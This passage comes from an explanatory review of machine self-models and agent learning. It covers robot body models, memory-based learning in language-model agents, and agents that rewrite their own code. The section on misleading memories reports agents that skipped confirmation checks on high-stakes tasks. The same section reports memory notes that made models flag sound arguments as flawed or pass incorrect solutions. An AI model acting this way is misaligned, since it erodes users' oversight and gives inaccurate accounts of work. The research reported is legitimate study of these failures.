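1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in much the same way during every movement so far.
3. It searches for a new movement on which those 15 bodies disagree most, and the robot makes that movement.
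4. After 16 rounds, the program takes the simulated body that fits the data best, uses it to search for a way of walking, and sends the resulting commands to the real legs.

Suppose the robot has three candidate models of its body left (the numbers here are invented). If it lifts a front leg, the models predict tilts of 4, 5 and 5 degrees, so the result would hardly distinguish them. If it pushes down with a back leg, they predict 2, 9 and 15 degrees, and a reading of 9 would count heavily against the first and third. The current AERA code doesn't choose actions to test competing models in this way. It waits for events to settle a conflict.

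The researchers compared this method with two others that used the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and the program then fitted its models to all of them at once. In the other, the robot alternated between moving and modelling, but still moved at random. The researchers ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

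| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements, alternating with modelling | Chosen movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error of the model | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Alternating by itself made little difference, so the benefit came from choosing the movements. With only 30 runs each, the gap between 13 and 8 correct layouts could be luck, but the differences in average error are too large for chance to explain.

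Even the best method got the layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and a robot in the field has no correct layout to compare its models with. It can only check how much its 15 models disagree. Runs that ended in closer agreement tended to have more accurate models, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, so agreement is a weak guide to the accuracy of any single run. The researchers used agreement to pick the best of their 30 runs and started every damage test from that run's model, whereas a robot at work would probably have only one run.

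The damage test was also easier than the first task because the program kept the layout it had already found and changed only the sizes of the limbs. It could therefore detect a shortened leg but not one reattached in the wrong place.

The self-model was good enough for walking. The researchers used it to generate 30 gaits. On the real robot, these gaits produced a clear forward trend, unlike random movements, although the distances differed from the predictions. After the damage, the robot found new gaits that kept it moving forward. The published results give an example of this but no average distance.

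### From stick figures to whole bodies

The 2006 robot did not learn everything about itself from data. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the robot's simulator already contained the relevant physics and mechanics. Hod Lipson, one of the Cornell researchers, later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory replaced the simulator with neural networks.

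*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), a Columbia press release, describes the first of these robots, an arm with four joints. The arm moved at random along about 1,000 paths of 100 points each, and a network learned to predict the gripper's position. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres.

The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it used the self-model without outside feedback. The second result is the better test of the model, because feedback can correct for a four-centimetre error. When the researchers fitted a deformed part, the arm detected the change, retrained its model and resumed work with what Evarts calls "little loss of performance".

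A robot arm that can predict only the position of its gripper may still hit something with its elbow. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore modelled the whole arm. Their network takes a set of joint angles and a point in space, and estimates the distance from that point to the arm's surface. A distance of zero means the arm would touch the point. To check a planned pose for collisions, the program runs the network on points spread over the obstacle.

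Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses, which took more than 17 hours at about eight seconds per pose. Chen and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the predicted surface and the recorded one, and found it was about one percent of the workspace.

Learning the robot's whole shape also helped with tasks that involve only one part. A small network added to the whole-shape model predicted the gripper's position with an error of about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design that had learned only about the gripper.

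In simulation, the arm had to touch a ball in each of 100 positions without hitting a block. In 95 cases, the planner found a path that the self-model predicted to be safe, and 92 of those paths worked. Chen and colleagues report a 97% success rate, but it is 92% if the five tasks without a plan count as failures. The three failed paths matter most where an obstacle might be a person, because the self-model did not predict that they would fail.

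Their arm could also diagnose some kinds of damage. If its prediction error had risen above its earlier level, the program searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's present shape and compared them with the angles it had commanded. In one test, the researchers unplugged a motor. The inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, indicating a broken motor. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles then matched the commands, so the change had to be in the arm's shape. The method assumes that either a motor has broken or the arm's shape has changed, but not both. After about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training, the model fitted the altered arm.

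### Learning from one camera

Five calibrated cameras around a robot are practical in a laboratory but not in most workplaces. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes a method that needs only one ordinary camera.

A single camera can't see the back of a stationary arm. But when the arm turns at its base, the camera gets a view from another side, much as if it had moved around the arm. The network uses these views to predict two things for any point in space: whether the arm fills it, and whether the camera can see it there. Multiplying the two values and adding the products along a line of sight gives the brightness of one pixel:

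pixel = sum of (density × visibility) along the line of sight

The pixels together form a predicted silhouette. The program compares it with the real one and measures the error as the average squared difference between pixels. On 2,000 test images, the network did better than two simple alternatives: picking a random training image and picking the training image with the most similar joint angles.

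Early in training, the network tended to settle on predicting an empty picture, which scores well on this measure because the background fills most of each image. Hu and colleagues restarted such runs and made the network focus on the centre of the image at first. They also acknowledge that comparing flat images is only a substitute for measuring the error in three dimensions.

The self-model let the arm trace a spiral and steer around obstacles at known positions, but the researchers report no success rates for either task. When they replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one, the predicted and real silhouettes no longer matched. Further training on new images reduced the error, and the researchers tried this with between 10 and 10,000 images.

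The researchers also describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of how the arm moves. This is slightly too strong, because the formulas for how the first two joints rotate are built into the model and the program requires the camera's position. They also painted the arms black and blue and filmed them against a plain background.

A delivery robot has no camera watching it from a metre away. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) addresses this problem with a robot that learned to model its own motion through a single first-person camera. The robot had 12 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and the researchers gave it no information about its shape or its task.

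Another recent method, Neural Jacobian Fields, predicts how each visible point on a robot will move in response to commands. This is useful for soft robots, which bend in ways that are slow to simulate. According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, a trained robot can control itself with one camera, updating about 12 times a second. But training requires several cameras, and engineers have to repeat it for each robot.

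### What a self-model adds

A robot can also learn to walk without a self-model, by trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated robots. One learner used its data to find rewarding actions directly. The other used the same amount of data, collected through random movement, to build a self-model, then practised inside that model.

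With only 1,000 recorded steps, the self-model's advantage was larger for robots with more degrees of freedom, and the number of degrees of freedom accounted for 90% of the variation. The correlation is strong, but it comes from six robots that also differed in other ways.

On a real four-legged robot with 12 motors and 6,000 recorded steps, the improvement from using a self-model was 3,000%. This is so large partly because the robot covered very little distance without one. The percentage also doesn't show how far the robot walked, since going from 1 centimetre to 31 centimetres would be the same improvement as going from 10 centimetres to 3.1 metres.

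The more lasting benefit is that a self-model can serve several tasks. A simulated robot that had learned to walk inside its self-model could learn to jump there too, without collecting any new data. The researchers still had to supply the reward for jumping, because the self-model predicts what the body will do, not which results are desirable.

But such a model covers more than the body. The robots collected their data while moving over a floor, so the network learned the effects of both the legs and the floor's friction. Its predictions would be wrong on ice, even though the body would be the same.

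A robot can distinguish itself from its surroundings by comparing what it predicts from its own commands with what it senses. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) explains that a close match suggests the robot caused the movement, while a mismatch suggests an outside cause. The same kind of matching can mislead people. In the rubber hand illusion, a person sees a rubber hand being stroked while feeling strokes on their own hidden hand, and the rubber hand starts to feel like their own.

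A mismatch is also ambiguous when a robot's body can change. If the delivery robot covers less ground than it predicted, its tyres may be worn or somebody may have held it back. One trip isn't enough to tell which, but if the robot falls short by the same amount on every trip, worn tyres are the more likely cause.

*Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for a robot to separate its body from its surroundings in camera images without human labels. A network predicts a future image from recent ones and the planned commands. In the simulated tasks, it described each scene with 2,048 numbers but could update only 32 of them as the commands unfolded. Its predictions are therefore best when those 32 represent what can be predicted most reliably from the commands, which is the robot's own body and any tool it is holding.

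Adding this prediction task to a standard learning algorithm improved the robot's performance on most of the simulated tasks. The self-model only affects how the network learns to represent images during training, and the robot never uses it to plan.

Nunes and colleagues also found that once the robot was pursuing rewards, its movements were no longer varied enough for it to learn how its body responded to commands, so they had to begin training with 25,000 steps of random movement. Any machine that learns on the job could face the same problem.

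### Predicting one's own mistakes

A machine can use a model of its body to predict what it will do, and it can also model how accurate its predictions are. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated agent two networks. A world model learns how the agent's actions affect what it sees, and what they call the self-model learns to predict the world model's errors.

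The agent is a sphere in a room with some objects. It can turn, move around and push any object that is close enough and in view. It has no task and receives no external reward. In one version, the world model must infer an action from images taken before and after it.

At each step, the self-model considers the latest images and a possible next action. It estimates how likely the world model is to make small, medium or large errors over the next few steps. Adding up the expected errors gives the action a score, and the agent picks actions at random with probabilities that favour high scores:

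probability of an action ∝ exp(β × score)

The constant β determines how strongly the agent favours difficult situations. Suppose β is 2, and the scores are 0.2 for turning, 0.5 for approaching a cube and 1.0 for pushing it. The agent pushes the cube 64% of the time, approaches it 23% and turns 13%. After the agent acts, the world model learns from its actual error, and the self-model learns from the difference between that error and the error it had predicted.

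As the world model improves, it stops making errors in easy situations and the agent moves on to harder ones. Haber and colleagues found that the agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement, then paid more attention to objects and eventually began to gather them together, although nobody had programmed this sequence. The agent's world model predicted the motion of objects better than several baselines, and what it had learned about images also helped with detecting, locating and recognising objects.

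The agent uses its self-model to make every choice, but this method can trap it. If it presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses. The images then contain no information about the force, so the world model can never learn to infer it. An agent that seeks errors could go on pressing forever. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested one remedy, a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of inferring the force. An agent with Schmidhuber's version of curiosity would stop pressing the object, because its predictions would never improve.

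A machine at work should usually avoid situations where it expects to make mistakes. One path planner, for example, learns to predict failures of its own perception and chooses routes that avoid them. A machine that kept work and play separate could use the same error model for both, avoiding likely mistakes at work and seeking them out in play.

### Networks that predict their own internal states

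A network can also model its own computation. Premakumar and colleagues trained networks to predict their own internal states alongside their main task (summarised in Tomaszewski, 2026, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*). The extra task made the networks simpler by several measures, and more regular.

This probably happens because a network can reduce its self-prediction error in two ways. It can get better at predicting its internal states, or it can change those states so that they are easier to predict. A robot arm can't straighten a bent link to match its self-model, but training can alter every part of a network. Nunes and colleagues suggest that something similar helps their robots, because having to predict their own movements encourages them to move in predictable ways.

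A low error is therefore ambiguous evidence of self-knowledge. A network whose internal states never changed would be useless, yet it would predict them perfectly. Training on the main task prevents this extreme, but the error could still fall mostly because the network became simpler. The self-predictions affect the network through training, like the self-model in Ego-Foresight, and don't guide any decision.

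### Networks that experiment on themselves

Tomaszewski proposes a more active method called Self-Interventional Learning. The system disables parts of its own network, measures how much the output changes, and learns to predict the effect of changes it has not tried.

To test the method, he built small networks with 24 components whose roles he knew but the learning program did not. Some components were critical. Others came in redundant pairs, where either member could do the job alone, or in complementary pairs, which worked only if both members were active. The program measured the effect of a change as follows:

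effect = average squared change in the output / variance of the original output

Disabling parts one at a time can't reveal a redundant pair. Suppose that disabling either member has an effect of 0.01, but disabling both has an effect of 0.30. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.28. In a complementary pair, disabling one member already stops the pair from working. If each separate effect is 0.20, the joint effect is also 0.20, which is 0.20 less than the sum.

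In the main experiment on learning, the program disabled each component once and then tested between 4 and 56 pairs of components. Across 30 networks, the average error on untested pairs fell from 0.034 with 4 tested pairs to 0.015 with 56. In a separate check, Tomaszewski shuffled the results so that each pair had another pair's outcome, and the error rose from 0.014 to 0.074. The program had therefore learned something about particular pairs, not just the typical size of an effect.

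In another experiment with 20 networks, it correctly identified the direction of the interaction in 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but in only 18% of complementary pairs. It found all the critical components, but so did simpler methods, such as disabling one component at a time.

Tomaszewski tried a rule that favoured testing pairs with similar connections, correlated activity or large individual effects. Learning was no faster than with random testing, although choosing tests had helped the Cornell robot. One possible reason is that his rule fixed the order of the pair tests in advance, whereas the Cornell robot chose each movement based on all its earlier results.

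He then tested whether the self-model helped the system make decisions. The system had to disable one of six pairs of components while doing as little damage as possible. Scores range from 0 for choosing the best pair to 1 for choosing the worst. The simple rule in the table adds the two components' separate effects and picks the pair with the lowest total.

| Type of decision | Self-model | Simple rule |
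|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs matter | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Complementary pairs matter | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All decisions | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Random choices scored 0.38 overall, so using the self-model clearly helped. But its overall advantage over the simple rule was small enough to be due to chance. The self-model was nearly perfect when redundancy mattered, but much worse than addition when it didn't. A system could switch between the two methods if it could tell which kind of decision it faced, but that would require more self-knowledge.

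The self-model in these decisions is a separate statistical program that uses decision trees, and the network it describes makes none of the predictions. It is a self-model only in the sense that the system as a whole models one of its parts, much as a second instance of AERA could monitor the first.

Tomaszewski also applied the approach to image classifiers, where the system had to choose which components to duplicate as protection against later damage. On pictures of clothing, accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher when the system chose with a learned model than when it tested a few candidates and kept the best. On a harder set of images and with a different type of network, the difference over 82 runs was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. In that second test, both approaches did worse than dropout, a standard training method that randomly switches off units so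 that the network doesn't come to depend on any of them. Dropout uses no self-model, and it beat the learned model by 4.4 points.

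## How do language-model agents learn on the job?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, over many steps. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so to learn on the job it must either store what it learns outside its weights or be trained further.

Suppose a user asks such an agent how much they spent on taxis last year. The payment service returns 20 records at a time, and the agent adds up the first 20 and reports a total that is far too low. It should have kept requesting records until none were left. It could store that lesson in four places:

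- its notes, where it writes that payment lists come in pages, and reads this before later tasks
- a library of skills, where it saves a working function that fetches every page
- its own program, where it rewrites the tool it uses to contact online services, so that the tool always fetches every page
- its weights, if somebody trains the model on this case and others like it

Notes are quick to write, and a person can read or delete them, but they help only if the model applies them properly. A change to the weights can affect everything the model does and is hard to inspect or undo. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) rates the risk of learning as low to moderate for memory, moderate for skills, high for weights, and highest for changes to the procedure that produces future improvements.

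Two systems from 2023 made the first two methods well known. Reflexion had an agent write a short reflection after each attempt and read it before the next one. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, saved working programs as skills and moved on to new tasks that built on those skills.

### From a failed task to a stored lesson

Many later systems had the model rewrite all its notes after each task, which can erase most of their content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that scored 66.7% when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

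Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate entries and changes only a few at a time. The same language model plays three roles. With the taxi question, the process would go like this:

1. As the generator, the model attempts the task, and a check shows that its total is wrong.
2. As the reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and works out that there were more pages.
3. As the curator, it writes a short entry about fetching every page. An ordinary program adds the entry to the list, along with counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm.
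4. When the user later asks about electricity bills, the model reads the list, finds the entry and fetches every page. It marks the entry as helpful, and the program updates the counter.

ACE's counters resemble AERA's record of each causal model's successes. But AERA checks predictions against observations, whereas ACE relies on the language model's judgement of whether an entry helped, which can be wrong.

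Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. All the methods in the table used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores are averages of four success rates.

| Method | When it learned | Had correct answers to learn from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 42.4 |
| Worked examples | Before the test | Yes | 46.0 |
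| GEPA, which refines instructions | Before the test | Yes | 46.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory method | During the test | No | 51.9 |
| ACE, starting without notes | During the test | No | 56.1 |
| ACE, starting with notes from practice | During the test | No | 59.5 |

Learning during the test most closely resembles learning on the job, because the agent attempts each task before it updates its notes. ACE gained 13.7 points this way, starting with no notes. Its published 7.6-point lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet includes the benefit of earlier practice, without which the lead is 4.2 points.

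ACE could learn without correct answers in AppWorld because the apps provided other feedback, such as whether a piece of code ran. That kind of feedback was often missing in two financial tests. When ACE learned during the test without correct answers, its accuracy still rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on calculations, but it fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on labelling items in company reports. A wrong label doesn't produce an error message, so the model can easily store a mistake as a lesson.

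ACE uses a fixed procedure for writing notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets one agent improve the procedure that another agent uses. Training was 13.6 times faster than with ACE and reached a higher accuracy on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

### When a lesson misleads

Even a lesson that was correct when the agent learned it can cause mistakes later. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows agents through a game whose left and right controls reverse between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent wrongly assumed that the controls in level 5 worked as they had in level 4, and it could not have discovered the problem in level 4 because its belief was true there. After the error, the agent in two of the runs made the direction a setting that it had to supply each time. In the third run,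 it only switched to the new direction and was wrong again in level 6.

An agent can also retrieve a lesson for the wrong task. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, an agent with a memory system called Hermes found a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task. *STRATA* (2026), which reports this case, adds links to the memory to mark opposites, which raised the system's ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. Detailed procedures are the most useful memories when they fit the task, because the agent can carry them out directly. They also do the most harm when used for the wrong task, so general advice is safer, though it helps less.

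*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) looks at coding tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. Some agents followed memories of tasks that were only superficially similar. Others relied on a remembered check that was too weak for the new task, or used a good practice where it didn't apply. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that most memory systems pass on what they retrieve without testing whether its assumptions still hold.

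Overgeneral notes are a problem even when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents during minor coding chores that they needn't keep asking for confirmation. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The researchers rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the instruction. The notes made agents skip checks on later tasks with much higher stakes.

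The same thing happened with notes about feedback. Some users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by errors that earlier feedback had not pointed out. With notes from those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes. Other users had asked for kindness at a painful time. With notes from those conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions instead of 22%.

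Keeping the full conversation instead of a note reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the experiments on confirmation, agents also drew overly broad conclusions from transcripts that contained the user's exact words. In some tasks with many steps, transcripts did as much harm as notes.

These results are compatible with ACE's. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks to which the lesson did not apply, so their figures show how badly memory can mislead an agent, not how often it does in ordinary use. The AppWorld tasks all used the same set of apps, so a lesson from one task was likely to apply to the next. An agent's real work will probably fall between these two cases, and the agent will need to know where each lesson applies.

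In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that carries out machine-learning research and stores lessons in memory. Each lesson includes the conditions under which it holds, what the agent found and what that implies for later decisions. The agent also keeps the original record as evidence. When its lessons aren't enough to decide whether an experiment is worthwhile, it runs a small pilot.

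Across 25 research topics, this agent scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best rival, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. A language model assigned the scores. The agent started each topic with an empty memory, so the experiment didn't test whether lessons from one topic would help or mislead it on another.

### Putting experience into the weights

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the results of its own actions, without anyone having to score them. They begin with expert demonstrations of tasks such as booking a flight. At each step, the agent proposes some alternatives to the expert's action, tries them and records what happens, such as the error message it gets for entering an invalid date.

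The researchers use these records in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict what each action leads to, by minimising

loss = −sum of log *p*(next state | current state, action)

The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually happened. Afterwards, the model trains on the demonstrations as usual. In the second method, the model compares the result of its own action with that of the expert's action, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. The explanation might be that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget while a $15 blue one doesn't. The model then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

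The table gives success rates in percent for a model with eight billion weights.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Predicting results | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat demonstrations alone on all eight benchmarks and with all three models in the main comparison. On unfamiliar household tasks, learning to predict results raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%. But when the model wrote explanations without having tried the alternatives, its success at shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Reflecting without seeing the results made performance worse, as with ACE's financial labels.

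Predicting results improves the network's world model, but all this learning happens before the agent starts work. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of world modelling and reserves the highest for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail.

### Why current systems may not count as learning by themselves

Dupoux and colleagues go further and say that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. In their view, the engineers do the learning rather than the machine, because people collect the data, choose the training method and decide when to build a new version. They also argue that a larger training set can't solve the problem, because the real world keeps changing and producing cases that were not in the data.

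Dupoux and colleagues' claim is true of the weights, but too strong for whole agents. ACE gets better during a test without anyone retraining its model. They could reply that people still designed how ACE learns, which is the work they want machines to take over.

One proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns by observing. It can handle large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, which can lead to new solutions but often takes a great many attempts. System A can help System B by simplifying what the agent perceives and predicting the effects of its actions. System M would switch between the two and select the data, both of which engineers do now.

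To build all this, they propose two nested processes, modelled on evolution and individual development. The outer process would shape System M and the starting states of Systems A and B. In the inner process, the agent would learn from its surroundings. They offer this as a roadmap and haven't tested the complete system.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Letting a machine edit its own program is another way to give it more control over its learning. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes itself only if it can prove that the change is beneficial. The newer system tests its changes instead.

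The system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its code. The system tests the new version on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. It archives every version that can still edit code, even if that version scores lower than its parent.

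After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The language model never changed, but the agents had learned, for example, to edit files more precisely, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so it was useful to keep weaker versions. Progress soon slowed when the original agent had to write every change.

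Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the improvement. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, the top-scoring agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. A benchmark that played no part in the selection gives better evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The improvement was smaller for the agent developed on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

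The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't learn on the job in the strict sense, because it improves itself on benchmarks, a process that took about two weeks for SWE-bench. Live-SWE-agent comes closer because, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

### Improving the way an agent improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that decides what to change next, and its designers wrote that procedure for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, make the procedure part of the program the agent can edit. They tested the system on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks reserved for the final test.

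| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Version that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents clearly beat the original machine, but its lead over the version people had adapted could be due to chance.

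The researchers then moved the improved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original procedure had a median score of 0, while the evolved one reached 0.630. Almost all the benefit came from the improvement procedure, since moving it alone gave 0.620 and moving only the part that solves tasks gave 0.100.

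This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. But a new system that could change its own procedure reached 0.610 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.640 for one that started with the evolved procedure. That difference could be chance, so the main benefit of the evolved procedure may have been faster improvement. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

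### Which of these agents model themselves?

These agents mostly store information about their tasks. ACE's counters also contain some information about the agent, because they record whether an entry has helped it. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores each version of itself and uses the scores to choose parents, which is a very simple model of competence. But the system has no lasting description of what it does well or badly.

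Hyperagents developed something closer to a self-model, although nobody designed one. One version wrote a program that compares its five latest scores with the five before them to see whether it is improving. Another stored notes about earlier versions, such as "Gen55 has best accuracy but is too harsh". It planned to combine that version's critical reasoning with the balance of a later one, aiming for 62–64% accuracy. These records describe the agent's own performance, and later versions consulted them when deciding what to change.

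Two proposals from 2026 include a self-model from the start but differ on who or what should write it. In Liu (2026), *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, the language model writes it. Every agent starts with the description "I am a neutral individual" and rewrites it using its 20 most recent memories. The agent also reflects on its actions and adjusts its tendency to be calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic.

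If an agent's description of itself used only recent memories, it could change quickly, unlike an AERA model based on a thousand trials. But the description also influences what the agent does next. An agent that once described itself as bad at spreadsheets might avoid them and, like the delivery robot with its ramp, never get the evidence to correct that view.

Liu's two tests examined the agents' personalities. In 30 simulations without a language model, agents that started out identical developed different and stable tendencies. Agents in the comparison group kept the same tendencies because the program never allowed them to change. Liu then gave numerical profiles of the agents to a DeepSeek model and had it answer interview questions as each of them. Its answers differed more between agents whose tendencies could change than between those in the comparison group. Neither test included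 the step in which an agent rewrites its self-description from memory, or measured whether a self-description was true or helped with a task.

Yang's design takes the opposite approach. The language model may interpret the self-model and suggest changes, but separate programs write the important entries. Estimates of what the agent can do must come from benchmarks and verified results. For each type of task, Yang represents the success rate as a beta distribution, which captures both the estimate and its uncertainty. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the average estimate is

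(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Six successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while sixty in a hundred give 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Like NARS, the agent could therefore tell a promising record from a well-established one. Yang also wants estimates to count for less, or the agent to test them again, after an important change to the model, its tools or its surroundings. A delivery robot that followed this rule would have a reason to retry the ramp after getting new wheels.

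In the same design, the agent would predict how each change to itself will affect its quality, cost and risk. Outside tests would then measure the real effects, and large errors would reduce the system's confidence in the agent's later proposals. Yang hasn't reported a working version, so there is no evidence yet that the estimates would be accurate or improve the agent's decisions. The estimates would also be hard to obtain for work like the financial labelling, where an agent often can't find out whether it was right.

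## How can a self-model be tested?

Testing a self-model requires comparing its predictions with separate measurements. A model of the body can be compared with how the machine moved. If the delivery robot predicts that a command will move it 80 centimetres, somebody can check the distance with a tape measure. A model of computation can be compared with execution logs, which record what ran, when and for how long. A separate program should keep these logs so that a fault in the self-model can't also distort them.

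Competence is harder to measure, because estimating a success rate takes repeated attempts. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, a simulated car drove every road segment on a test map 50 times. Even with 50 drives, the estimated success rate for a segment the car completes half the time is only accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Real robots often have data from far fewer attempts. In a user study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), one robot estimates that it can put a can in a basket three times out of five. If that estimate came from five attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

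There are four main ways to test a self-model: score its forecasts, change the system to see whether the model changes to match, compare the model with an outside observer, or remove it to see whether the system performs worse.

### Scoring forecasts

The machine can state its chance of success before each task, and the tester can compare these forecasts with the results. Suppose the delivery robot crosses the ramp ten times when the ramp is dry and ten times when it is wet. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of forecasting those trips.

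| | Dry ramp | Wet ramp | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 9 successes in 10 | 3 successes in 10 | – |
| Informed forecasts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.150 |
| Constant forecasts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Overconfident forecasts | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.235 |

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. The informed forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and so are the constant forecasts of 0.6, because 12 of the 20 trips succeeded. But the constant forecasts are useless for deciding when to use the ramp. They are always below the break-even point of 0.75, so the robot would take the 20-minute safe route every time. With the informed forecasts, it would use the ramp on dry days and average 14 minutes on those trips.

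The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the trip succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Unlike calibration alone, the score separates the informed forecasts from the constant ones. But it doesn't measure how useful a forecast is for a particular decision. The overconfident forecasts score almost as badly as the constant ones, yet they lead to the right route on every trip, since 0.7 is still below 0.75.

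If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a machine can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second part depends only on the task. It is 0.25 for a task that succeeds half the time and about 0.05 for one that succeeds 95% of the time, so comparing the scores of robots that do different jobs is misleading. A good score also doesn't mean that a robot does its job well, because one that always fails and always forecasts failure gets a perfect score of zero.

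### Machine self-confidence

Some robots report confidence on a different scale. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework called factorized machine self-confidence. Their main example is a simulated truck that has to deliver doughnuts before a motorcycle gang catches it. The framework, an early version of which appears in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), has five factors:

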